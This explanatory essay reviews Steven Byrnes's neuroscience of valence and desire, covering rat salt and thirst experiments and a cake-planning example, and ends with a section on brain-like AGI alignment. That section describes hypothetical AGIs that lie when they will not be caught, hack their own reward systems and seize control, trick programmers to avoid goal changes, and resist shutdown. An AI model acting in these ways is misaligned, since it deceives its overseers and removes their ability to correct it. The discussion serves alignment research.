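The eight-second delay is hard to square with this explanation, because the rats approached the salt lever within a few seconds of its appearance, several seconds before any salt would have arrived. Byrnes answers that the situation just after the lever appears is very similar to the one just before the squirt, so the rat generalises from one to the other. On this account, an unbroken cue matters more than time as such, which fits the common finding that animals learn a weaker association when there is a gap between a cue and what follows it.

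Better evidence came from an experiment that happened to test two actions. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then tested them when they were full. Those that had never eaten the pellets while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to look for food. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Hunger and fullness immediately affected how often the rats opened the flap, the last step before eating, but affected lever pressing only after incentive learning. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues later replicated the lever result in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

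Byrnes acknowledges that the flap may have smelled of food. But a more systematic study from 1995 found that incentive learning only slightly affected actions just before the outcome and had a bigger effect on earlier actions. Dayan and Berridge describe something similar for cues. The effect of a cue that directly predicts food changes as soon as the food loses its value, whereas a cue that predicts another cue is less affected.

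### The watermelon and a correction

Byrnes also uses Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine, and threw up in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the melons on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. In Byrnes's terms, the idea of watermelon, before Dickinson saw any, produced a positive valence guess but no noticeable prediction of nausea. After he gagged, the valence guess changed too, and he wouldn't have set out for watermelon again.

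Dayan and Berridge suggest another explanation. Dickinson may have set out with only a vague idea of juicy, pleasant food in mind, without the particular taste that had become disgusting. His prediction would then not have been specific enough to trigger nausea, however close the watermelon was. The story fits both explanations, because a melon on a stall is both closer and more vivid than an imagined one.

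In January 2026, Byrnes added a note saying that he had oversimplified. After Dickinson gagged, even the distant idea of eating watermelon would probably have made his stomach churn, which is a visceral reaction. Byrnes still thinks valence guesses reach further than visceral predictions, but at least in people, some visceral predictions reach further than his account had allowed. This may be because the brain has several nausea assessors, some more sensitive to weak triggers than others, and eating the watermelon let one set train another.

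The correction also makes the theory more consistent, because Byrnes needs visceral predictions to explain why thinking about a debt can turn someone's stomach even if the debt isn't due for months. But the correction weakens his explanation of the thirst experiment, which depends on a prediction that disappears within a few steps across a cage. Rats may well differ from people in this respect, as Byrnes suggests. Without measuring how quickly these predictions fade in either species, it's hard to say in advance which outcomes are too far away to produce them.

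### Pressing a lever that never gave salt

Dickinson and Nicholas (1983), in *Irrelevant Incentive Learning during Instrumental Conditioning*, found what looks like a counterexample. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink with or without sodium. When they later induced a salt appetite, the rats that had earned sodium pressed faster, even though the lever no longer delivered a drink. Hunger and thirst didn't have this effect. The rats had to walk from the lever to the drink, so a prediction of salt should have faded before it could influence the pressing.

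A follow-up experiment resolves most of the problem. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had two doors, one with salt water behind it and one with plain water. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the salt-water door, while the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. Both groups got the same amount of salt water. When the experimenters induced a salt appetite, the two groups pressed the lever equally often, and rats that had tasted more salt water during training pressed more.

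Byrnes concludes that the prediction of salt was attached to the cage, not the lever. The rats were always in the cage at the moment they tasted salt. When they were there again and short of salt, the Steering Subsystem issued positive valence for more or less whatever they were thinking of doing, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to think of.

This fits well with the 36 rats that earned one drink with the lever and another with the chain. What those rats had learned about a drink affected only the action that earned it, as expected if the valence guess responds to the content of a thought. The salt appetite increased lever pressing regardless of what pressing had produced. Salt also gives a rat no special advantage in choosing the right action. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which rats with a new salt appetite did not pursue the actions that would get them salt until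 they had tasted it in that state.

Balleine's rats that trained while full are harder to explain. They had eaten pellets in the cage throughout training, so by the same reasoning the cage should have triggered predictions of food, and these should have made the rats press more when hungry. Instead they pressed slowly. Byrnes allows that visceral predictions may differ in how easily the brain learns them and how fast they fade. Perhaps salt becomes linked to a whole cage more readily than food does, but nothing else in the model predicts this.

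### What the rats might have learned earlier

Shipley and Colwill tried to reproduce the thirst result in 1996 and couldn't. Their thirsty rats favoured sugar water immediately, without any special experience. Shipley and Colwill had used a weaker sugar solution, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they tried a weaker one. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that very dilute sugar water tastes much like plain water, which every rat has drunk when thirsty, so these rats had done their incentive learning before the experiment began.

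This supports the learned route, because the valence guess for water could generalise to a drink that tastes like water. Distance can't explain it, since a weaker drink is no closer to the lever than a stronger one.

It also raises a difficulty for the salt experiment, as Byrnes concedes. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times, and their ordinary food probably tasted a little salty. Their valence assessors could then have learned that salt is good when salt is low, without an innate rule. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation but says it would be worth checking. The sugar-water results are some evidence against it. If experience with plain water didn't generalise to strong sugar water, it would be surprising if faintly salty food prepared rats for a solution that had disgusted them dozens of times.

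### Model-based and model-free learning

Dayan and Berridge interpret the salt experiment using a distinction common in neuroscience and machine learning. A model-free system stores only how good a cue or action has been in the past, while a model-based system represents what will follow, so it can work out a new value when circumstances change. Theorists had usually assumed that Pavlovian learning, in which a cue predicts an outcome whatever the animal does, was model-free. But a model-free system would have kept the rats away from the salt lever. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the lever must have brought to mind the taste of salt itself, separately from how unpleasant it had been, and that the rats' brains then evaluated the taste according to their current state.

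They suggest that when an animal has to act to get something, the model may rely on remembered values, so the animal has to taste the outcome again to update them. They also discuss an alternative from Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, in which a model-based system might calculate that sugar water is now more valuable, but with uncertainty because the state is new. An old habit would then control behaviour until tasting the drink removed the uncertainty. This explanation of the thirst experiment doesn't require visceral predictions to fade.

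An earlier model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues describes the effect of a changed state mathematically:

Ṽ = (r + log κ) + γV(next)

Here Ṽ is the motivational pull of the cue, r is its learned value, and κ (kappa) represents the state of the body and brain. The last term is the discounted value of what comes next, as in the TD formula. When the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is zero, so the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2 and the last term is zero, κ must exceed about 7.4 (with natural logarithms) for the cue to become attractive. The formula describes the reversal but not how the brain produces it, and Dayan and Berridge say that nobody has yet given a full algorithm.

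Byrnes's innate route could be the missing mechanism, but he objects to calling it model-based. The salt rule is innate wiring that, unlike the world-model in the cortex, doesn't predict anything, and he thinks using the same label for both hides this basic difference.

Byrnes's other objection is to Dayan and Berridge's description of habits as model-free. Someone who has often walked to a shelf for sweets may start walking there without thinking of the sweets, because repetition has given the walk positive valence of its own. Byrnes replies that the thought "I'm walking to the shelf" is as much a product of the world-model as "I'm walking to the shelf to get sweets". The two thoughts differ only in whether they include the outcome.

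The objection about innate rules matters more. If Byrnes is right, instant revaluation should work only for needs that evolution has provided a rule for, whereas a general planning system should have no such limit. Dayan and Berridge also consider how many kinds of outcome innate subcortical circuits could handle, so they and Byrnes disagree less than their labels suggest. The objection about habits is mostly about terminology. Byrnes still needs to distinguish thoughts that include an outcome from thoughts that don't, because only thoughts that include the outcome can change as soon as it loses its value.

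### Human evidence

Many psychologists have linked model-based learning with deliberate judgments and model-free learning with automatic ones. In *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) tested this link in three online experiments with 751, 989 and 832 people.

Earlier work had seemed to support the link. People learned that choosing one fictional group led to a shape that won points, and that choosing another led to a shape that lost points. When the shapes later swapped outcomes, people's automatic preference for the first group didn't change. Melnikoff and Kurdi replicated this but found that participants also considered the first group morally better. A preference based on moral character could survive the swap even if it came from a model.

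They therefore replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds, which powered a machine that gave a piglet food or water. One resource made the piglet grow and the other made it shrink. After 20 rounds of trying to grow the pig, some participants learned that the resources now had opposite effects, while others learned that the smallest pig would win. The participants never saw what this meant for pinecones and seeds, so they had to infer it.

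Participants' automatic preferences changed anyway. On a test of how quickly people pair each item with good or bad words, the preference for the originally useful item was 0.38 without a change, 0.21 when the effects reversed and 0.22 when the goal reversed. In the last experiment, people judged abstract paintings just after glimpsing a pinecone or seed, and the preference measured this way fell from 0.21 to 0.03 after either change.

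These results make it hard to treat automatic judgments as purely model-free. They fit Byrnes's account, in which the valence guess is automatic but responds to everything in the current thought. But they don't show that the distinction between model-free and model-based judgment is wrong. Melnikoff and Kurdi point out that a model might simulate events in the background and use the simulations to train stored, model-free values. The piglet game didn't change anyone's bodily needs, so it can't test the innate route.

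### What behaviour can and can't settle

The salt experiment is strong evidence that the brain doesn't store only one learned value per cue, and the thirst experiments are evidence that it doesn't automatically apply its current needs to every outcome it can foresee. Inferring a particular mechanism is much harder, because even someone who accepts Byrnes's model could explain the thirst result by distance or by a difference between salt and sugar water, and the salt result by either route. Byrnes doesn't rate these experiments highly as a way to learn about the brain. He would rather know which neurons connect to which, and what an animal does when someone stimulates or destroys them.

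Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. When the salt lever appeared during a salt appetite, Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens shell rose 1,700% above normal, far more than with the appetite alone. Byrnes places some of the visceral assessors in the shell. But he says the assessors' predictions stay the same and only the Steering Subsystem's response changes, so he would have to treat the extra activity as a consequence of that response, perhaps through dopamine. Fos builds up too slowly to show whether the activity or the response came first.

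## Wanting a cake: how desires and plans form in people and artificial agents

The rats only had to cross a cage, but people work towards things that are weeks away. Byrnes's example is a prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. In his story, he ate a slice two years ago, loved it, and has wanted another ever since. He wants it enough to drop hints in a blog post before his birthday.

### The first bite

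Byrnes already had a concept of himself eating the cake before he tasted it. The cortex can build such concepts without reward, because it learns by comparing its predictions with what happens. If someone had asked, he would have said the cake would be very good. But his Thought Assessors predicted only a mild reaction, because they learn from Steering Subsystem signals, not from his beliefs.

When he took a bite, taste signals went to the insula, a part of the cortex, where they fed into his world-model. They also went to the medulla in the brainstem, where innate circuits responded with salivation, hormones, a change in heart rate and high valence. These responses were stronger than the assessors had predicted, so the Steering Subsystem sent them corrections. The concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" was active in his cortex at the time, so from then on it produced a high valence guess,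 and he liked the idea of eating the cake.

Byrnes uses cocaine to show how far belief and assessment can diverge. He has never taken it and is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent. Reading papers about the drug barely retrains the assessors, which is why people get addicted to cocaine from using it and not from reading about it.

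### Which idea gets the credit

The bite corrected the assessors, but Byrnes had many things on his mind at that moment, and credit assignment determines which of them he will want again. He thinks that, as a first approximation, whatever thought is active when the correction arrives gets the credit. This can lead to the wrong thing getting credit, as when the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but was coming down with flu.

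The brain seems to reduce such mistakes in several ways. If someone punches Byrnes in the back while he is thinking about a TV show, his attention has to switch to the punch before the assessors update, or he would learn to expect back pain when he thinks about the show. Some assessors may also receive only certain inputs. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the nausea assessor gets input from the taste cortex but not from areas for sight and sound.

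Food poisoning can take hours to cause nausea, so learning which food was responsible requires a different timing rule. Taste neurons in the insula stay in a special chemical state for several hours after they fire, and Byrnes proposes that the brain links the nausea to the neurons still in that state. The brother of one of his readers ate mushrooms, got carsick later that day, and hated mushrooms from then on.

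The first concept to get credit for an outcome also tends to keep it. Once that concept predicts the outcome well, there is no prediction error left for the assessors to learn from, so they don't learn to credit other concepts. Psychologists call this blocking.

### From a daydream to a phone call

Byrnes describes a series of thoughts about the cake, each more "real" than the one before: idle musing, a possible plan to get some, a decision to carry out the plan, and finally a forkful on its way to his mouth. He invites readers to imagine the same steps for asking out a crush and to notice their heart rate rising at each one.

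He gives no formula for this, but a simple product illustrates it. Let g be how good the assessor has learned the cake is, and ρ (rho) how real the thought is, from 0 to 1. The valence guess is then v = ρg. The numbers below are invented.

| Thought | ρ | v before the first bite (g = 1) | v afterwards (g = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle musing about the cake | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A possible plan to get one | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
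| A decision to carry out the plan | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7 |
| A forkful nearing the mouth | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The assessor learns early in life that the most real thoughts about a thing often come just before the thing itself, and that less real thoughts often lead to more real ones. This pattern holds for toys and outings as well as cake. So one good bite of cake raises the value of all these thoughts about cake at once, from the least real to the most real, and Byrnes doesn't have to learn separately that phoning a bakery is worthwhile.

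A plan can then form without a separate planning module. Suppose he is thinking about the cake and remembers a bakery that sells it. Valence rises from 1 to 4, so the thought stays. Then he recalls that the bakery has closed down, which makes the plan less realistic, and valence drops. He thinks of another bakery, valence rises again, and soon he is calling it.

He can't skip straight to the most valuable thoughts, because his world-model prevents him from believing that there is a fork in front of him, or that he has a workable plan when he knows the bakery has closed. To reach more valuable thoughts, he has to find a better plan or act.

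Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of this step. The ladder explains why a good plan survives once it comes to mind, but the Thought Generator still has to come up with the plan, which is much of what makes planning hard. Climbing towards higher valence can also get stuck when the only good route starts with a step that seems worse.

### Ordering a cake while nauseous

Suppose someone feels terribly sick while phoning to order a cake for next week. An assessor weakly predicts that the thought of ordering it will lead to eating. Because of the nausea, innate circuits respond to that prediction with negative valence, so placing the order feels a bit disgusting. In Byrnes's account of rats, visceral predictions fade within seconds, but he thinks they play at least some part in people's long-term planning.

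He can still place the order, because the strict split between override mode and defer-to-predictor mode is a simplification. Byrnes expects the Steering Subsystem to often mix the two, perhaps by a weighted average. If the valence guess for the order is +6 and the innate response is −4, equal weights give +1, and he makes the call. If worse nausea raises the innate response's weight to 70%, the result is −1, and he puts the phone down.

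He could then try a different thought about the same call, perhaps picturing himself as someone with foresight who doesn't base decisions on a passing mood. This thought may get positive valence even though "order a huge cake" did not.

### Daydreams and workable plans

In the 2022 version, a thought counted as more real the more strongly it activated the concept of eating the cake. Eli Tyre, a reader of the sequence, objected that a vivid fantasy of eating the cake surely activates the concept more than looking up a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating cake.

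Byrnes replied that some signals in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell which they are having. The valence assessor would learn early on that these signals help predict good outcomes. It wouldn't learn that fantasies are worthless, because they sometimes lead to plans and can trigger reward on their own. In January 2026 he rewrote the passage so that it no longer depends on what real-ness is. He says strength of activation is probably part of it, along with other cues. The reply is plausible, but "real-ness" now means whatever signals distinguish plans from fantasies.

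Byrnes cites an experiment by Nadine Dijkstra of University College London and colleagues, published in 2025, to support the part about strength. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes the method. People in a brain scanner looked at a screen of visual static while imagining stripes that sloped either left or right. Faint stripes appeared on the screen half the time, and participants had to report whether they saw any. They were more likely to say yes when imagining the pattern they were looking for, even if the screen showed only static.

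Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples, predicted whether people judged the stripes to be real, and seemed to be the sum of activity from imagining and seeing. The researchers think another region, the anterior insula, compares this total with a threshold. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, had already found that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals. They gave each participant only one trial, because people quickly learn to expect real images.

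This supports Byrnes's view that other parts of the brain can use the strength of activity as a cue to reality. But the participants were judging whether stripes were in front of them. Whether someone daydreams about a cake next week or firmly plans to eat it, the cake isn't in front of them, so the experiment bears mainly on the top of the ladder, where the fork is real. Nobody has yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more real. Strength also can't be the only cue, since even a very vivid image of a pink elephant probably won't convince anyone that the elephant is there.

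Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) similarly argue in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that neither sensory richness nor a feeling of voluntary control always separates imagination from perception, so the brain has to combine several cues. They also explain why imagination would reuse the brain systems used for perception. Someone can imagine tasting tea-flavoured jelly to judge whether it would be nice, but that judgement can only come from connections learned through real eating. This is close to Byrnes's idea of assessors that react to an imagined cake.

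Sensory strength may matter less when people imagine richer scenes. Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) reports on eight people who together spent more than 60 hours in a scanner. When they imagined whole scenes or conversations, their brain activity overlapped most with the activity seen in perception at later stages, after the brain has turned sensation into meaning. A learned concept of "eating cake" would belong at those stages, but the overlap doesn't distinguish a daydream from a plan either.

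### Wandering thoughts and borrowed plans

Another reader wondered why people don't drift from one pleasant thought to the next, from cake to a weighted blanket, and never get anything done. Byrnes answered that the thought of lying under a blanket doesn't have much valence. The pleasure comes mostly when the blanket goes on, and then the mind wanders. The ladder may also help explain this, since moving from musing about cake to planning to get some raises valence, while moving to musing about something else usually doesn't. A thought that stays also tends to bring up related ones. People do drift, and in the model this can happen whenever the distraction has higher valence.

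A more basic criticism, from 2023, is that the cake example isn't really planning. The critic likes cake too but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead, and suspects that Byrnes does so because he learned it from other people. On this view, the brain mostly doesn't learn that the phone call leads to the cake, because the cake arrives a week later. People instead pick up habits, such as applying to college or founding a company, that look like plans because cultures have kept the ones that worked.

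Byrnes can easily answer part of this. Knowing that orders lead to deliveries is a matter of prediction, and someone can learn it by being told. The reward problem is smaller if the idea of the cake connects the call to the eating, as the idea of the sweater did on the stairs. He can also accept that other people supply many of the options. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that people imitate others because they want to. They are more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does. Culture could therefore affect which plans come to mind, while valence determines which ones people adopt.

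The two sides, which both rely mainly on introspection, still disagree about how much people can plan without a script from their culture. The critic accepts that some people reason backwards from a goal but thinks most behaviour is borrowed. Someone must have been the first to order a cake in advance, though that person may have needed only to change an existing habit slightly.

### The hunger striker

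Wanting cake has an obvious innate source. Byrnes thinks that when someone is on a hunger strike for freedom, their wish to eat and their wish for freedom both come ultimately from innate drives in the Steering Subsystem, though the person might attribute the first to instinct and the second to reason or their best self. In Byrnes's account, the person eats or keeps fasting depending on which wish is stronger.

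If the wish for freedom came from reason alone, Byrnes asks, why would the striker care about freedom rather than ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes? If the answer is that freedom leads to something else, the same question applies to that. At some point, a thing has to feel good or bad in itself. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* adds evidence from machines and animals. If MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, received a reward of zero whatever it did, it would produce random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression.

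The argument depends on the premise that the cortex starts without useful content. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker reject that premise, and if they are right, some social motives could be innate in the cortex. The argument also doesn't identify the drive behind the wish for freedom. Byrnes says science can't yet explain even why he sometimes enjoys doing a silly dance in front of a mirror.

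In Byrnes's theory, "me" and "my urges" are both concepts in the learned world-model, and neither is a direct view of the brain's anatomy. Some people who accept the two subsystems identify the Learning Subsystem with "me" and the Steering Subsystem with "my urges", which Byrnes says contradicts almost everything in his theory. The cortex couldn't pursue freedom without positive valence from the Steering Subsystem.

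The contest seems unequal. The striker might ask friends to take away any food, but is unlikely to make clever arrangements to make the fast fail. Byrnes argues that such schemes require thinking about oneself, and that people strongly associate thoughts of themselves with how they look to others. This brings in social drives such as pride, which support the fast.

In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, Byrnes uses a similar idea to explain why the wish for freedom feels like "really me". He proposes that people experience a motive as their own desire, whichever drive is behind it, when the thought of having that motive also has positive valence. The striker likes the idea of freedom and likes being someone who cares about it. Food appeals to the striker too, but being someone who gives in to hunger does not, so hunger feels like an urge from outside.

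### An artificial agent that wants things

If programmers build an AGI on these principles, they will write its Steering Subsystem, including the reward function that determines when and how to override valence. They won't write its desires directly, because those will depend on which learned concepts get the credit, as with the cake.

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* describes two ways this can go wrong. Outer misalignment means the reward function rewards the wrong thing. If people press a reward button whenever the AGI does what they meant, it could end up torturing them unless they press it. Inner misalignment means the valence assessor learns something different from what the reward function rewards. Suppose programmers punish the AGI for lying, but only when they notice. "Lying is bad" and "getting caught is bad" fit its experience equally well,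 and it may not have a concept of honesty yet. The difference appears only when it thinks of a lie that nobody could detect. An intelligent agent will keep having new ideas that the assessor's past corrections don't cover.

Greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because an AGI could understand perfectly well what its designers wanted without wanting it too, just as Byrnes understands what cocaine would do without wanting any.

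The AGI might also think "I will alter my own Steering Subsystem". If the scorecard for this thought is good, the Steering Subsystem issues positive valence and the AGI goes ahead. Whether it wants to raise its own reward this way depends on whether it has a concept of reward and whether that concept has received credit. Most people want to feel good but also care about other things, and Byrnes thinks an AGI could be similar.

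This creates a dilemma for the designers. If the assessor learned to predict reward perfectly, it would give a very high score to a plan to hack the reward system and set valence as high as possible. If it predicts reward imperfectly, the AGI is by definition misaligned with its reward function. Byrnes concludes that designers should sometimes want the assessor to stay wrong, and that they need a way to prevent it from learning that hacking would produce high reward. An AGI that hacked its reward system could also be dangerous, because it would expect people to repair it and might seize control of its surroundings first.

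An AGI with other goals might resist changes to its motivation. If it wants to cure cancer and sees that its programmer is about to give it a different goal, the thought "I will let this happen" gets low valence because a cure would then be less likely. The thought of tricking the programmer gets higher valence. The same steps, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources, help with many different goals, which is called instrumental convergence.

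As the example of ordering a cake while nauseous suggests, a change in the Steering Subsystem can immediately make a long-term plan less attractive, without any new learning. Programmers could likewise give an AGI separate assessors for drives such as curiosity and altruism, and change the weight of each drive while the AGI is running. Byrnes considers this an important safety feature, though he isn't sure how to use it.

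In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that without new ideas, a brain-like AGI would be ruthless by default. He contrasts it with language models, which learn first by imitating human text and pick up some human decency along with human abilities. A brain-like AGI would treat what people do as information about the world, and would copy it only if it had a reason to. He adds that language models become less reassuring as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in their training.

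Byrnes proposes to solve this problem by borrowing from human social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he calls the reward function "by far our most important intervention point" and discusses two rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. He fears that this reward alone could lead a powerful AGI to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that others approve of oneself, and in people it develops into pride in being honest and helpful.

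Byrnes isn't sure that this pride would survive in an AGI too powerful to get caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures being found out, and an AGI might know that it would never be found out. But people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whose approval they can't win by manipulation.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes the need for human-like drives. The essay agrees that safety will depend largely on something like virtue, and not on AIs sharing people's long-term goals. But it argues that this virtue needn't resemble human virtue, as long as it produces safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets. Byrnes thinks that sincere honesty and helpfulness have to come from pride in one's self-image. The essay admits that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its scruples permit. Byrnes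 similarly worries that, under his own approach, an AGI's long-term goals could gradually displace its virtues.
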